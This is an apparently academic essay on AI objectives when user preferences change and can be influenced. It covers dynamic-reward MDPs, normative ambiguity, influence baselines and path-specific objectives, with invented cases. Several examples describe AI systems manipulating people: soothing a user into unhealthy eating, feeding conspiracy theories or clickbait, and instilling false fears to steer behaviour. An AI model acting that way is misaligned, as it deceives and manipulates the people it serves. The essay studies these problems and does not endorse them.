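# Whether an AI Objective That Resists Bad Influence Must Rest on Value Judgements

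## Background: an assistant that can change what its user wants

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want them to. The usual approach is value learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and then acts on it. Developers of recommender feeds use clicks for this, and developers of chatbots use people's ratings of the answers. People's wants change, partly because of the system itself, but nearly all such methods treat them as fixed.

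*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of this. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changes to users' feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These findings bear more directly on mood and political attitudes than on preferences, since neither concerns what users wanted from Facebook. They are still relevant because, in the formal model below, moods and beliefs are part of what determines a person's ratings.

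The model comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which begins with an example. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Should the assistant follow her earlier request or her new one? Now suppose the assistant helped cause the change. Its training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raised her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, but she is truly content and happy with how she got there. She might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

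Four terms describe what happened. Alice's *preference state* is whatever in her determines how she rates outcomes at a given time; worried Alice and soothed Alice are in different states. Her *reward function* is the set of numerical ratings she gives the AI's actions in a particular state. Worried Alice might rate a refused burger at 8, while soothed Alice might rate it at −5. A *policy* is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions, such as "refuse every request for fast food". The *objective* is the formula that engineers build the AI to maximise, and it scores a whole course of events, including changes in Alice. Here the objective was her future satisfaction. Soothing her was the policy that scored best on it, so a designer who dislikes the result has to look at the objective.

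### The model in notation

Engineers usually describe step-by-step choice with a Markov decision process, or MDP. The world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. A single reward function assigns a number to each step. The task is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

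Carroll and colleagues extend this to what they call a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the preference states that the person could come to have, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that the world and the person move to a given new pair of states after an action
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), a separate reward function for each θ

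Because T includes θ, the AI's actions can change the person as well as the world. Each R_θ covers every possible step, so a person in one state also rates what the AI does while she is in another. For example, while Alice is worried, she already has a view about how the assistant should treat her when she is soothed.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They take R_θ to be whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would produce from a person in state θ. They restrict Θ to states that at least one policy could bring about.

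An objective then takes the form U(ξ), where ξ is the full record of world states, preference states and actions. The AI's designers look for the policy with the highest expected U. An ordinary MDP has only one set of rewards to add up, so the designers hardly notice that they are choosing U, but a DR-MDP has several sets.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An AI can face conflicting preferences even in a case with one person, two preference states and two actions. At each step the AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure puts him in the state θ_influenced, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing returns him to θ_natural, or keeps him there. In θ_natural, he wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. In θ_influenced, he wants the AI always to show them to him, even if he stops believing them.

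| Who is rating | AI does nothing | AI exposes Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues give the two ratings for exposure in their discussion of Bob. The ratings for inaction come from a companion example about an AI personal trainer, which they describe as mathematically indistinguishable from Bob's.

If the AI exposes Bob on *k* of ten steps, natural Bob's total is 10 × (10 − k) − 100k, or 100 − 110k. Influenced Bob's total is 100k − 100 × (10 − k), or 200k − 1000. Each exposure lowers natural Bob's total, which peaks at 100 when *k* = 0, and raises influenced Bob's, which peaks at 1000 when *k* = 10, so no value of *k* is best for both.

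Carroll and colleagues call this situation *normative ambiguity*, where "normative" means concerned with what ought to happen. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises E_π[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], the expected total of the ratings when the same θ is used at every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. An ordinary MDP is never normatively ambiguous, because it has only one reward function.

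Preferences can change without producing any ambiguity. Suppose that influenced Bob, though hooked, rated exposure at −20 and inaction at 5, as a smoker may wish that nobody would sell him cigarettes. Doing nothing would then be best by both sets of ratings, and the designer would not have to choose between them. The problem therefore depends on the ratings, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They defend theirs as ones that a person in each state might plausibly report. The example is also artificial in other ways, since nobody becomes a conspiracy theorist in one sitting and recovers the moment the feed stops showing such content. But they offer it as proof that a certain kind of failure exists, and the artificiality does little harm to that purpose because an objective that is supposed to work in general has to work in this case too.

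One option is to combine the ratings of both selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted aggregate of past, present and future values. With equal weights, Bob's two totals sum to 90k − 900, and the AI should expose him at every step. If influenced Bob's ratings carry half the weight of natural Bob's, the sum becomes −400 − 10k, and the AI should leave him alone. The recommendation changes at a weight of 0.55. The table does not determine the weight, and scholars dispute whether −100 from one self measures the same thing as −100 from another.

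### Three answers

Can facts about Bob settle what the AI should do? The dispute is easier to follow with three words pinned down.

A *substantive* normative choice is a judgement about which preferences, influences or ways of living are better or have authority, when facts about the person's preferences don't settle the question. For example, a designer makes one if she ignores the ratings Bob gives after he has been influenced because she thinks a life devoted to conspiracy theories is worse.

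A *procedural* condition restricts how preferences may change without ranking the preferences themselves. For example, "Disregard any preference that arose through deception" rules out both a lie that makes Bob a conspiracy theorist and a lie that makes him a sceptic again.

An objective is *neutral* when facts about the person's preferences fully determine it, so that two designers who agree on those facts but disagree about how to live would write the same formula. Suppose the owner of a music player would prefer quiet music at work in every preference state she could reach. An objective that rewards quiet music during her working hours is then neutral.

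The engineering answer is that better technique is enough. On this view, Bob's case is a measurement problem. People act clumsily on wants they have always had, and a good enough learner would infer those wants anyway. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is a recent formal version of this view. The person chooses actions and receives rewards from a reward function she does not yet know, while the AI must infer her preferences from her behaviour alone. An apparent change of preference can then be a person finding out what she likes. Much real-life change is surely like that, and in those cases the designer needs a better estimate of the person's preferences rather than an ethical judgement about them.

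The weak point is the assumption that a person has a single reward function. It belongs to a wider outlook that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call "preferentist" and reject in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. On this view, preferences represent human values adequately, rationality consists in satisfying them as far as possible, and AI should align with them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function, or that engineers could recover it if she did. Inferring it from ordinary behaviour would require a correct model of every bias that separates what she wants from what she does, and earlier theoretical work has shown that no method can learn such biases in general. The alternative is to ask her when she is fully informed and impartial, but nobody ever reaches those conditions. Their model also assumes that the designer knows all of Bob's possible states,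 his ratings in each, and how the AI's actions move him between them, yet the ambiguity remains.

An engineer can still fairly reply that imperfect techniques produced the ratings in the table, so someone could know all the ratings without knowing everything about Bob. The remaining question is whether some single thing underlies both sets of ratings, and it is hard to see what observation of Bob would establish that.

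Defenders of the procedural answer accept that preferences really change, and they judge a change by how it came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, takes this approach in its rubric for spotting distorted value judgements. The rubric exempts a user who reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result is authentically hers, even if her position has changed and whatever her new position is. Kanwal and Tran likewise want limits on how an AI may change a person, including a requirement that she endorse the course of events afterwards. But they disclaim any "theoretical guarantee of neutrality", and within those limits they want the system to pursue a well-being that includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing", which is a substantive standard on any reading.

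A purely procedural answer runs into difficulty in its definitions, because saying that reflection gives a preference authority and flattery does not is already a judgement about better and worse influence. A procedural condition can therefore avoid ranking preferences and still rest on a substantive choice. Its defender can show that facts about the person, such as their own wishes about how others may influence them, determine the condition. Or she can concede the judgement and argue that people with opposed ideas of a good life could all share it.

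The remaining answer is that substantive choices cannot be avoided. Carroll and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that choosing a standard of optimality in an ambiguous case is a normative choice, because someone has to specify which reward functions the AI should serve. Elsewhere they say more mildly that such judgements are "hard to avoid". One partial way around them is to let the AI do only what every reachable self would rate at least as highly as inaction, but in Bob's case that means doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

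*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) shows how closely engineering and ethical work can be connected. If someone's moral judgements shift over time, some shifts are "legitimate" and the AI should follow them, while others are not, depending on why the judgements shifted. Finding the cause is an empirical task, but deciding that a deliberated answer outranks a hasty one is an ethical one. Few people would dispute that decision, or the decision to side with natural Bob. If all the required judgements were that easy, the third answer would be true but not very interesting. It is interesting because assistants and feeds also affect people's hobbies and party politics, where no such agreement exists.

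### What a designer has to choose

Someone who sits down to write an objective faces four decisions. The order matters, because the later ones lean on the earlier.

1. What counts as a preference. A person who declines breakfast because she has just eaten it has hardly changed her tastes. Carroll and colleagues think that satiation and changes of belief should generally not count as changes in the reward function, but their model leaves the boundary open. It matters for Bob. If exposure changes only his beliefs, a designer could model those separately and rate every step as Bob would if his beliefs were correct, and his two selves might then agree. She would have to decide which beliefs are correct.

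2. Which baseline to use. Influence is a difference between how a person's preferences develop with the AI and how they develop under some stated course of change, the baseline. Carroll and colleagues take as their baseline the inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. With Bob that is clear enough. A news feed, however, has to show something. In an example about clickbait they treat ordinary news as the default, since a feed that ranks by upvotes would probably serve it, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

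3. Whose ratings count. The formula U(ξ) needs a judge for each step: the person as she is at that moment, as she was at the start, as she will be at the end, or as she would have been without the AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this general kind and find that each permits influence people would object to or forbids nearly everything. Once the designer has settled on one, the DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP and the rest is optimisation.

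4. Which limits to set on influence. A ban on all influence would rule out tutoring and therapy, where changing the person is the point of the exercise. A partial ban needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues see a trade-off here. A designer can add value only where every self agrees, and risk privileging inaction, or she can make contestable calls about acceptable influence, and risk getting them wrong.

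## Deciding what counts as a preference

Carroll and colleagues leave the decision about what counts as a preference to engineering practice. They define a reward function as the output of the best available learning technique, so θ also includes anything that technique can't separate from a person's preferences.

Current techniques do little to separate preferences from mistakes. Most assume Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]). E[U(c)] is how much she can expect to like *c*, and β measures how reliably she picks what she likes. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. Suppose a reader clicks on a sensational headline four times as often as on the news story beside it. With β set to 1, the formula implies that the headline is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more to her than the story.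 The formula allows for random slips but not for systematic mistakes, so if the headline fools her into clicking, the technique treats her click as a sign that she likes it. Carroll and colleagues note that the same logic may imply that a weak chess player wants to lose.

Some factors are easy to remove from θ. A designer can treat hunger as a fact about the world and write one reward function in which breakfast is worth 5 to someone who hasn't eaten and 0 to someone who has. This works because the person accepts that rule whether she is hungry or full. The designer could try the same with Bob, making conspiracy theories worth 100 while he believes them and −100 while he doesn't. But Bob rejects that rule in both states, because in each he wants his current preference to apply to both. Whether a passing condition can safely stay out of θ is therefore partly a factual question, which depends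 on whether the person accepts the same rule with and without the condition.

### One reader and three classifications

In an invented example, Nora's feed shows her more and more sensational headlines. She clicked on one in ten of them in January and six in ten by June. Only one in twenty of the articles behind them delivers what its headline promises. In January she rated an article that delivers at 8, an empty one at −2 and an ordinary news story at 2. By those ratings, an average click on a sensational headline was worth 0.05 × 8 − 0.95 × 2, or −1.5, to her. At least three explanations fit the rise in clicks.

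| Explanation | Nora in June | Worth of an average sensational click | Verdict on the feed | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preference | Enjoys empty articles and rates them at 3 | 3.25 | Serves her well by her June ratings, badly by her January ones | Nothing, if her June ratings count |
| False belief | Thinks half the articles deliver | She expects 3 and gets −1.5 | Misled her | Accurate labels |
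| Lapse of self-control | Knows the odds and clicks anyway | −1.5 | Tempted her | Fewer such headlines, or a blocker |

If Nora has a new preference, her case is a mild version of Bob's, and the designer still has to decide whose ratings count. If she has a false belief or a lapse of self-control, the feed scores badly throughout on a single set of ratings. But the formal model counts only changes in θ as influence. If the designer keeps beliefs and willpower out of θ, the model implies that the feed never influenced Nora's preferences in either of those cases, and a rule against influencing preferences would not stop it. The designer would need separate rules to protect Nora's beliefs and her self-control.

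The same change can count as a harm or a benefit depending on how it is classified. Carroll and colleagues describe a reader who rates clickbait highly at first and then becomes disillusioned with the feed. They record her disillusionment as a change in her reward function. But she may have learned how bad the articles are, in which case her preferences stayed the same and her beliefs improved.

An engineer could largely tell these explanations apart by experiment. If Nora stops clicking when an accurate summary appears beside each headline, she had a false belief. If she installs a blocker when offered one and feels relieved, she had a problem of self-control. If she ignores both and goes on clicking happily, the evidence favours a new preference. Lapses of self-control are common enough to take seriously. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) cites several studies that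 document self-control problems with social media, and models users with economists' theories of multiple selves and of excessive weight on immediate rewards.

Calling a choice a lapse requires a standard that the choice falls short of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a listener who opens a music app at work because she wants calm music, though she is also a fan of singer X. Her deliberate side decides whether to press play, her impulsive side decides how long she listens, and the platform profits from longer listening. If she would listen to singer X for 40 minutes and calm music for 20, the platform earns more by offering X unless she turns X down more than half the time. The example assumes that calm music is what benefits her. Few people would object to that assumption while she is working, but a designer who made the same assumption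 about her evenings would be deciding how she ought to relax.

### Rating outcomes under correct beliefs

Carroll and colleagues mention the remedy for false beliefs that came up in Bob's case, an objective that rates every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The feed would then gain nothing by misleading Nora. However hopeful she is about a headline, the objective scores the click at −1.5, so the feed does better by showing her ordinary news, which scores 2.

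Much of this proposal is factual, and economists have a way to measure its main component. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method by Kőszegi and Rabin that infers beliefs from bets. Suppose Nora can choose between winning ten dollars if the next article delivers what its headline promises and winning ten dollars if a coin lands heads. If she bets on the article, she thinks its chance is better than half. A count of past articles puts the chance at one in twenty, so she is mistaken. The only assumption about her tastes is that she prefers more money to less and better odds of winning it to worse.

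The method needs a frequency to compare her belief with. Bob's theories may include claims that anyone can check, but they probably also include claims such as "officials can't be trusted", for which there is no agreed count. Deciding which beliefs are correct on contested claims gives one party to a dispute authority over the other, a problem that hardly arises for headlines.

An AI that maximises the ratings people would give under correct beliefs can still have a reason to deceive them. Carroll and colleagues describe a man, Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. Suppose that Charlie's original view of the danger was accurate. The calm, correctly informed Charlie would rate the outcome as ideal, because he now drinks two units, while the frightened Charlie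 rates it at −5. The AI therefore has a reason to give him a false belief. It gains nothing by deceiving him about how good the outcome is, but it does gain by deceiving him into producing that outcome. A designer can fix this by counting the fear or the deception against the result, but she then has to say how heavily it counts.

She also has to decide when a corrected rating should override an actual one. Imagine a patient who wrongly believes that a harmless medicine is poison. He would rate taking it highly if his beliefs were correct, so the objective rewards an assistant for slipping it into his food. Whether his refusal still deserves respect, even though it rests on a factual mistake, is an ethical question, and most doctors would say it does.

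### Idealised preferences

Philosophers have proposed correcting much more than beliefs. Roderick Firth argued in 1952 for judging things from the standpoint of an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything. Richard Brandt's 1959 version of the observer is closer to a human being, well informed, impartial and calm, with a vivid imagination, but otherwise normal. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, suggested that AI should aim at "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky meant humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to one person. Her idealised preferences would be her "true reward function", and the designer could ignore all her other preferences.

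Their practical objection, which they raise against any single reward function, is that engineers can't recover it. They also have a reason to doubt that it exists. It would have to represent what a person wants overall, across all her different selves, and that requires one correct way to weigh those selves against each other. A designer choosing an objective is looking for that same weighting. Perhaps each preference state has its own true reward function, and perfect measurement would reveal a real conflict between them.

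The practical objection is weaker than it looks, because engineers constantly approximate quantities they can't measure exactly. An assistant that consulted Nora when she was rested and informed would surely do better than one that counted her clicks at midnight. But approximating something requires knowing which changes bring the estimate closer to it. More information and less fatigue plausibly do, but impartiality is a different sort of condition. A mother who wants her own child to do well would lose much or all of that preference if she became perfectly impartial, and whether she should is an ethical question. Calm and vivid imagination can also conflict, since someone who vividly imagines a famine may not stay calm. A designer who prefers her calm judgement to her distressed one has ranked calm above vivid imagination.

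### An experiment on unstable answers

Designers who can't reach ideal judgements might still hope to separate real changes of mind from noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports an experiment that shows how much a record of choices can help them do this. The researchers asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as the life years a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

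Depending on the pair, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. They were most consistent on pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. To look for shifts in how people decided, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, used the models to predict answers to 10,000 random pairs, and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

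They then divided participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

- 147 people had steady answers and steady models. They relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.
- 49 had steady answers but shifting models. They also came to rely on fewer features.
- 55 had unsteady answers but steady models. They used many features throughout.
- 153 were unsteady on both measures. They used the most features and changed the weight they gave to each.

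The groups matter for training AI. A small neural network trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both.

The researchers warn against reading the groups as separating change from noise. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what matters to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. People who kept using many features may have had unformed views, or may have given each case the complicated thought it deserved. The choices look the same either way, and the researchers call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone.

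Some of the measured instability also comes from the method. A median split labels about half of any sample unstable, and a model fitted to 60 answers will vary somewhat even if the person's preferences don't. The 6–20% figure depends on neither, but it describes laypeople making hypothetical decisions over days, with nobody trying to influence them. Real changes of moral outlook may take years.

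As a remedy, the researchers suggest asking people for their reasons. That would help, but their own data show that people's stated reasons can conflict with their choices. People who completed all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these scores and the weights inferred from their choices was largest among people with steady answers, who tended to say they had used more features than they did. The difference was only borderline significant, and it did not show up in people's rankings of the features or their written explanations. Where such a gap exists, though, a designer has to decide whether to treat the mother's statement that she weighed everything or the record of her choices as her preference.

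### The case for leaving it to psychology

The strongest argument that this step is empirical compares it to medical diagnosis. Doctors can distinguish a fever from heatstroke without any view about how to live, because the two have different causes and treatments. False beliefs, lapses and new tastes also have different causes and respond to different remedies, as Nora's case shows. If a diagnosis is wrong, we need better psychology. Some diagnoses are undisputed. Even Infante and his co-authors, who criticise this whole approach, accept that customers on a confusing tariff who pay more than they need to for identical energy are making a mistake.

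Methods for learning from biased feedback are also improving. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to be biased, and adjusts β for each one instead of using a single value for all feedback. Judgements that are probably biased can then count for less. This improved the learned rewards even when the bias detection was imperfect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) surveys methods that infer a person's goals and mistaken beliefs together, and cites a result that irrationality, if modelled correctly, can make goals easier to infer.

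*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes the point more precisely. If all we know about a learner is that, over time, she does about as well as if she had known the best choice from the start, then her behaviour in general shows only which action she prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the rest. If she follows Boltzmann rationality while she learns, the error in her inferred rewards is bounded, and the bound depends on how often she visits each situation. A better theory of how people learn would therefore let us infer more about what they want. Psychologists can't get that theory from behaviour alone, but they have other evidence, including reaction times, bets and people's own accounts.

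Even a complete explanation of an inconsistency may not show which choice was right. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups faced the same choice of going home with a mug or with cash, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Psychologists have a good explanation, which is that losses weigh more heavily on people than equal gains. But that doesn't show that the mug was really worth $3.12 to the sellers, or $7.12 to the choosers. Similarly, office workers picking a snack to eat a week later chose unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, than just after lunch. Hunger explains the difference, but it doesn't show that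 a healthy snack was the right choice.

Infante and colleagues argue that attempts to correct choices that depend on how options are presented assume a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences are distorted by human psychology. They ask readers to picture a cafeteria customer who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise ordinary. The position of the cream cake on the counter might still affect whether he took it, because none of those abilities determines how much he should want cake.

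A defender can drop the idea of an inner agent and look instead for the consistent set of preferences closest to those a person actually has. This works well for someone who cares about her health and regrets every sugar binge but still eats the cake, because most of her attitudes favour fruit. It doesn't settle the price of the mug, because $3.12 and $7.12 are equally consistent and neither fits the data better.

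Some methods of correcting a person's choices require a judgement about which of his attitudes are errors. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and have only his inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. An analyst estimates how far he misjudges probabilities and how much extra weight he gives to losses, then corrects for both and recalculates what he would choose. Misjudged probabilities are errors on almost any view. The extra weight on losses may also be an error, or the patient may prefer not to risk going blind even for an equal chance of an equally large improvement. Measuring his loss aversion more accurately would make the recalculation more exact, but would not show that it was a mistake for him to be loss averse.

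## Choosing a baseline: what the person would have wanted without the system

Once a designer has decided what belongs in a person's preference state, she can ask whether her system changed it. Preferences also change for other reasons, so a before-and-after comparison isn't enough. She has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and she has to define "otherwise".

### The formal definition

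Carroll and colleagues define influence in three steps:

1. Under the inaction policy π_noop, each possible sequence of preference states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on), written ξ^θ, has some probability. They call this distribution, P(ξ^θ | π_noop), the *natural reward evolution*.
2. A policy π influences the person if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
3. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

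Influence in this sense differs from change. Suppose Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. In the model, he returns to his natural state after one step if the feed does nothing. A feed that keeps showing him conspiracy theories therefore influences him, even though his preferences never change. If the feed does nothing, he ends up with the opposite preferences, but the feed has not influenced him.

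The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, so a feed that makes someone slightly fonder of jazz influences her, as does one that recruits her into a cult. This is reasonable as long as "influence" isn't read as an accusation, and Carroll and colleagues don't use it as one. Because of the word "every" in the third step, if two policies are equally good and one of them leaves the person alone, the objective creates no incentive by this definition, although training might still produce the other policy.

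Kanwal and Tran measure influence at each time *t* as the distance between the person's expected preference state under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy π₀. They cap both the distance at any moment and the running total. But comparing averages can miss influence. Suppose a feed is equally likely to move a moderate voter to the far left or the far right. Her expected position on a left–right scale stays in the middle, so the distance is zero. Carroll and colleagues compare whole distributions, so by their definition the feed has influenced her.

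### Doing nothing in practice

Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to pin down in practice, and advise more caution about influence wherever it is especially hard.

A search engine has to put its results in some order. If it returned a blank page, the user would try another search engine, so "doing nothing" would amount to using a competitor's ranking. Alphabetical order would favour firms whose names come early in the alphabet.

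If the baseline is an AI tutor that sits silent for an hour, the pupil may learn from the silence that she isn't worth helping. The designer could instead imagine that the school never bought the tutor, but would then have to decide whether the pupil would have spent the hour with a teacher, a textbook or a video game.

The designer also has to choose when the do-nothing course starts. If someone has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year, losing it suddenly might distress her badly, whereas never having used it would not. Restarting the comparison each day makes prediction easier but misses gradual influence. Suppose the chatbot lowers the user's trust in her friends by one point a day on a 100-point scale, and that on any given day her trust would have held steady without it. Each daily comparison shows a loss of one point, so a limit of two points a day would never catch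 the decline, even after 60 days, when she has lost 60 points. A comparison that runs from the first day would catch it, but after several years the designer would be guessing what her life would have been like without the chatbot.

### Five possible baselines

The easiest baseline is the person's initial preferences, which a designer can record without having to predict anything. For an app that someone uses for an afternoon, this may be the best choice. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call it "very crude" in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, because people change anyway. Someone who uses an app from age 13 to 18 will look heavily influenced even if the app had no effect on her, while an app that kept her tastes as they were at 13 would look harmless.

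An inaction baseline better matches what people usually mean when they ask whether an app changed them, because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway, such as those from growing up, falling ill or reading the news. But nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system, so the designer needs a comparison group or a model. The baseline also takes the person's other surroundings as given, however bad they are. Kanwal and Tran think that a no-intervention baseline suits limits on manipulation but falls short where preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. An app that talks a gambler out of his next bet departs from that baseline, and so does one that talks him into a bigger bet.

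A random or simpler system has the advantage that engineers can build and run it. Researchers studying whether social media platforms amplify some content most often compare a platform's algorithm with a feed that shows the newest posts first. In their 2022 paper, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues start from an ideal user who can see and digest all the available content and has full control over how her preferences develop. They use random recommendations as a practical stand-in. This removes the algorithm's choices, but the user sees only an arbitrary handful of posts, mostly on the platform's most common topics. Newest-first feeds favour whoever posts most often. Random replies make no sense for a chatbot, so its designer would need a simpler chatbot as the baseline, and that would influence people too.

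Comparing the system with a human in the same role allows for large, welcome changes in the person. A good maths teacher can leave a pupil loving algebra, and an AI tutor that did the same would be within the baseline. People also have long experience of what teachers, doctors and librarians may properly do. But the designer has to say which human she means. If she chooses the average tutor, she accepts that tutor's prejudices, and if she chooses a good one, she has to say what makes a tutor good. Some systems have no human counterpart, since nobody has ever picked posts individually for a million readers. A pupil-by-pupil comparison would also not show that one teacher's odd opinions reach thirty pupils, while an AI tutor's might reach millions.

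The most ambitious baseline is a world without such systems. Feeds affect what newspapers print and what friends talk about, so they still influence a woman who deletes the app. Studies that switch off one person's account miss this part of the effect. Only this baseline includes all of it, but nobody can observe such a world. The world before feeds was not free of influence either, since television and advertising already shaped what people wanted.

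Kanwal and Tran conclude that the baseline should depend on context. In some settings they would compare the AI with minimal intervention, and in education perhaps with a human tutor. This is sensible, since comparing a tutor with silence would be absurd, but someone still has to decide what each context calls for. Two parents might agree on a human tutor as the standard while one imagines a tutor who passes on the family's religion and the other a tutor who encourages doubt. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and list the choice of baseline among the modelling decisions that involve normative commitments.

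### One opinion measured five ways

In an invented example, Leila's city is debating a congestion charge, and an AI assistant chooses the news she reads. Her support for the charge, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 50 in January and 58 in June. Suppose researchers could work out exactly what her support would have been in June under each baseline.

| Baseline | Her support in June would have been | Effect of the assistant |
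|---|---|---|
| Her initial opinion | 50 | Pushed up by 8 |
| Inaction: she reads her usual newspaper, which is campaigning for the charge | 64 | Pushed down by 6 |
| The assistant picks articles at random | 58 | Unmoved |
| A librarian picks the articles | 61 | Pushed down by 3 |
| No AI news assistants exist, so the newspaper never starts a campaign to win back readers | 54 | Pushed up by 4 |

All five rows can be true at once. An opponent of the charge could cite the first row to accuse the assistant of bias, and a supporter could cite the second to do the same. Better measurement would not settle their argument, because they already agree on every number.

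The choice of baseline has practical consequences if the designer limits influence. Suppose the designer lets the assistant move Leila's opinion by up to five points from the baseline. Her June score must then fall between 45 and 55 if the baseline is her initial opinion, or between 59 and 69 if it is the opinion she would have held had the assistant done nothing. Her actual score of 58 breaks both limits. The assistant would have to make her less favourable to the charge to meet the first limit, and more favourable to meet the second. Penalising departures from a baseline therefore gives the AI a reason to move people towards it.

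### Path-specific objectives

Perhaps a designer can avoid setting such limits by ensuring that the AI gains nothing from changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method for this, meant to spare designers the "unenviable task" of writing down which preferences are desirable. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, as political beliefs are. The method lets delicate things change but stops the AI from earning reward by changing them.

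The method starts from a diagram of causes. A feed's choice of headlines affects today's clicks directly. It also affects the reader's taste, which affects tomorrow's clicks. In the kind of diagram that Farquhar and colleagues use, there can be an incentive to control the reader's taste only if a path of arrows runs from the AI's action through her taste to its reward. The designer can't cut that path in the world, since headlines do affect taste, but she can cut it in the scoring:

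1. She marks the reader's taste as delicate.
2. She picks a default action and predicts how the reader's taste would develop if the AI took it. Farquhar and colleagues call this prediction the "natural" distribution.
3. For each action the AI might take, she simulates everything else that would follow, but sets the reader's taste to its predicted values.
4. She trains the AI to choose the action with the highest total reward in that simulation.

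The AI maximises U(π, Z_ā, a), the total reward if it takes action *a* now and follows policy π afterwards while the delicate state Z develops as it would have under the default action ā.

Suppose that sensational headlines would get two clicks from a reader today and six tomorrow, because seeing them today would increase her taste for them. Ordinary news would get three clicks each day. An AI that maximises clicks chooses the sensational headlines, by eight clicks to six. Now suppose that the AI takes ordinary news as the default and counts the clicks she would make with the taste that ordinary news would have produced. Sensational headlines would then get two clicks today and only three tomorrow, so the AI chooses ordinary news, by six clicks to five.

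Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. The agent earns 10 if it pushes him into the river and takes the short path, and 1 if it goes the long way round. When the designer scores every action as if the person were still on the path, pushing him gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if he ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path, even if it pushed him in by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often what we want. It is less attractive when the agent influences a person's preferences. If a feed accidentally gives a reader a taste for sensational headlines, it can keep showing them to her, because each new decision takes her current taste as its starting point.

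The method needs a baseline at the second step, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one. The designer can simulate how the delicate state would develop under a default policy, write a rule for how it usually develops, or freeze it at its present value. They consider the default policy the most principled option but say it should be "trustworthy", which an engineer can't determine from the causal diagram.

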